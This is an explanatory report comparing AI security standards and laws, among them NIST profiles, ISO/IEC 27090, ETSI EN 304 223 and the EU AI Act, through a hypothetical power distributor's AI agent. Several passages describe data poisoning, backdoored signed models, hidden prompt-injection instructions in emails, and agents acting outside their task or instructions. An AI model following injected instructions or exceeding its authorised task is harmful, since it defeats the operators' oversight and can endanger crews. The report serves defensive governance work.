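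Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, just as they can against ISO/IEC 27001. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems but lacks a mature set of controls matched to specific attacks. Its annex does include a process for recording where data came from, but a company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. The distributor could therefore list data poisoning as a risk, choose a weak response to it, and still earn the certificate.

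| Document | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Threat list | In use and regularly updated |
| Supply-chain guidance from eight countries | Guidance | Updated in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Published in October 2026 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Guidance | Preliminary draft |
| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Selected and adapted controls | Outline of one overlay |
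| ETSI EN 304 223 | Auditable requirements | Published in December 2025 |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Auditable controls | Published in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable management system | Published in December 2023 |

All eight are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract says otherwise.

### NIST's unfinished supplements

The two NIST projects would be the easiest to add to an existing security programme, because they extend frameworks that many companies already use. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the outcomes of CSF 2.0 to AI. The preliminary draft gives each outcome AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3, separately for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary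 Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). Its examples include power grids that balance loads with AI (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*).

The profile wouldn't bind anyone, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence. First NIST has to finish it. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during the year. In mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", hence the new name.)

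The overlays, which each adapt controls from SP 800-53 to one kind of system, are further behind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026 and planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June. In early December, the project's page had no announcement of either draft.

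In one of the outline's two examples, which is close to the distributor's situation, a company uses AI to predict equipment failures, automatically creates maintenance work orders, and updates the model based on which maintenance proved necessary. The outline also settles some questions of interpretation. For example, it applies least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so an auditor would no longer have to decide whether a model counts as a user.

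The outline lists 59 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, including provenance and restricting inputs to trusted sources. None comes from the SP 800-53 families on contingency planning and incident response, which contain the main controls for backups and recovery. NIST calls the list incomplete, and the assumed moderate baseline already includes backups, but not a way to find a copy of a model from before it was poisoned.

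An overlay made only of existing controls can't add missing ones, though NIST has invited proposals for new controls. The distributor would also have to wait for the volumes on generative AI and agents. NIST plans to release the agent volume last and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then, organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, according to NIST.

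### ISO, ETSI and the Cloud Security Alliance

ISO/IEC 27090 offers more help with specific attacks than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a web page by the firm IsecT, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. The advice covers how each attack works, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. IsecT criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The emphasis on detection also fits poorly with assume-compromise planning.

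The most definite requirements come from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. Its standard EN 304 223 was developed from a British government code of practice and covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive through a document or other outside source. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* counts 13 principles across five phases, from design to end of life. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), like other ETSI standards, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which makes compliance easier to audit than with most guidance.

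Meeting the ETSI standard doesn't by itself establish compliance with European law. Under the EU AI Act, companies are legally presumed to conform if they follow a "harmonised" standard that the Commission has officially recognised for that purpose. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation.

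The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a longer list of 243 controls, against which companies can publish self-assessments. Many of the controls will look familiar to an established security team. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* compared each one with the older SP 800-53 catalogue and estimated that SP 800-53 covers 74.4 per cent of a control on average. It rated coverage as at least 65 per cent for 198 of the 243 controls, and below 40 per cent for only two.

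Those ratings are one project's judgement, and an average can hide a serious gap. For example, a company could have every policy document in the matrix and still have no way to stop the agent from following instructions in an email.

### Ten questions for suppliers

The distributor buys or downloads most of its AI system, so it also needs terms for its suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and updated it on 5 March 2026. NCSC New Zealand published its own page for the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a day after the update.

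The guidance names six components of the supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It treats infrastructure and hardware together. Under these headings it gives ten questions, such as how a supplier ensures that nobody has maliciously modified its model. The agencies advise buyers to:

- identify suppliers and subcontractors, and check their security and handling of data;
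- require inventories of the software and AI components;
- require suppliers to report and respond to vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them;
- divide security responsibilities in the contract, where they can also restrict the use of their data for training, secure audit rights and set continuity requirements;
- maintain a registry of approved model versions and an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.

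These terms would be useful in a contract with a cloud provider, but less so for the distributor's open-weight model, because a company that downloads a free model usually accepts a standard licence it can't negotiate. A truthful answer may also be uninformative, since a signed release can still contain a backdoor.

The agencies leave each organisation to set the priorities through its risk assessment. They recommend security tools such as model scanners but warn that the tools' effectiveness can be hard to verify. They refer readers to more specific advice on AI agents.

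### Can coverage be measured?

Several studies have tried to measure or compare how well AI standards cover security. The most quantitative is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025). It examines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a toolkit from Britain's data-protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI.

Five researchers read each document line by line, recorded every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and rated each concern for probability and severity. Four outside experts reviewed a subset of the concerns, and a concern in that subset was kept only if at least three of them accepted it. The audit identified 136 concerns. Its abstract reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed and that 80 per cent of the ICO toolkit's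 high-risk concerns remain unresolved.

Each percentage is meant to be the share of the flaws the researchers found in a document that they rated high or extremely high. It doesn't measure how much of AI security the document covers, because the researchers didn't check the text against an independent list of attacks. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which flaws they listed. If they rated 54 of 78 flaws high or extremely high, the gap is 69.23 per cent. If they had also listed 22 minor ambiguities, the gap would have fallen to 54 per cent without any change to the NIST framework.

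The published percentages also disagree with the counts in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* itself.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

The three documents barely differ on these counts, so the counts don't support the claim that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap. A later passage gives the NIST gap as 56.41 per cent, and one table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The researchers rate concerns with a matrix in one place and numerical scores in another, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

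The individual findings are more useful than the percentages. For example, the NIST framework doesn't define "acceptable limits", so two companies could interpret the phrase very differently. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents weren't written mainly as security standards and that their own ratings are subjective. High agreement among the researchers shows that they applied their method consistently, but they didn't check for concerns they had all missed.

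All three documents date from 2023 or earlier, so the study can't show whether newer standards have similar gaps. It also left out NIST's companion profile for generative AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), that profile came out in July 2024 and contains more than 200 suggested actions.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares governance frameworks and risk models along eight dimensions, including whether they assess different attack techniques separately. Most of its ratings are coarse, such as "partial" or "no", and the paper uses them to motivate its own method. A better measure would need agreement on what counts as adequate protection for each component. *AI Security Priorities* lists this among the open questions for future standards.

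### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of this into law. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

These high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

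The listed high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. A European counterpart of the distributor would have to decide whether its agent is such a component. Its lawyers could argue that the agent only manages paperwork, while a regulator could answer that a wrongly closed order leaves a dangerous line unrepaired. Article 15 applies only if the agent is high-risk, however much the crews rely on it. In that case, if the company built the agent for its own use, it would probably count as the provider and have to meet Article 15 itself.

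Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

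The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trained the distributor's model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24.

The model is below the threshold, so its developer would have no security duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model individually, even though thousands of companies might build on it. The distributor fine-tunes weekly, but on far too small a scale to count as a general-purpose model developer itself.

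A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 defines "adequate" more specifically. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. They must also track every copy of the weights, encrypt them, restrict the interfaces that reach them, and commission outside security reviews. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

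The code focuses on theft, although it also includes checking training data for signs of tampering. Its security commitment stops applying to a model once the developer publishes the weights, but a company that downloads the model still needs to know whether someone corrupted it before release.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main security duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

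The law requires developers to describe their protections, but it sets no minimum level for them and doesn't require an outside security audit. A developer could comply by describing modest protections and keeping to them. It may also withhold details from the public version of the description to protect its security. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but theft or alteration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a rival copied a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer might have no duty under this provision to report it.

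New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law covers the distributor or the small suppliers of its connectors.

State law can also give a voluntary standard legal weight. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that Colorado's original AI Act let companies cite the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

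### What the documents do about each gap

The table lists the strongest provisions on the four risks that general frameworks left uncovered or only partly covered, and on restoring a model. The AI Act provisions apply only to high-risk systems, and only once the duties for those systems take effect. The ETSI provisions bind only organisations that adopt the standard.

| Gap | Required | Recommended |
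|---|---|---|
| Authentic but poisoned data | ETSI: developers record where public training data came from. AI Act: measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Eight countries: quarantine, testing and trusted sources |
| Signed but backdoored model | ETSI: test models before use. AI Act: measures against poisoned pre-trained components, where appropriate | Eight countries: repeated tests, scanners, and pruning or fine-tuning the model |
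| Instructions hidden in input | ETSI: checks on inputs. AI Act: measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate | ISO/IEC 27090: advice on detecting and mitigating prompt injection |
| Authorised agent outside its task | ETSI: only the permissions the system needs. AI Act: human oversight | Five Eyes agencies: human approval of consequential actions |
| Restoring a model | ETSI: recovery plans that account for attacks on AI | ETSI: the ability to restore a known-good state |

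Each gap therefore falls under a requirement in at least one document, and MITRE ATLAS lists most of the attacks. But meeting the requirements is much easier than solving the problems. The tests that ETSI requires can miss a backdoor's trigger, and an agent with only the permissions it needs can still close the wrong work order.

The ETSI standard says that developers are likely to discover data poisoning only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document their public sources in advance. This is a sensible use of the assume-compromise principle, but the requirement covers only public sources, so the distributor would still need its own ledger and cap for the contractors' reports.

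Nothing in the table requires the distributor to check a closure against a crew's own record, and a general standard could hardly be that specific. But it could require that evidence for a consequential action come from a source the agent can't alter. An auditor could test that rule more easily than a requirement for "appropriate" measures against malicious input.

Guidance on recovery is the least developed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and write related guidance on compromised training data and models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies have already issued ten voluntary practices for frontier model developers on agents that act outside their instructions, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

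Until the broader guidance exists, the distributor has to decide for itself how long to keep snapshots and what counts as evidence that one is clean.
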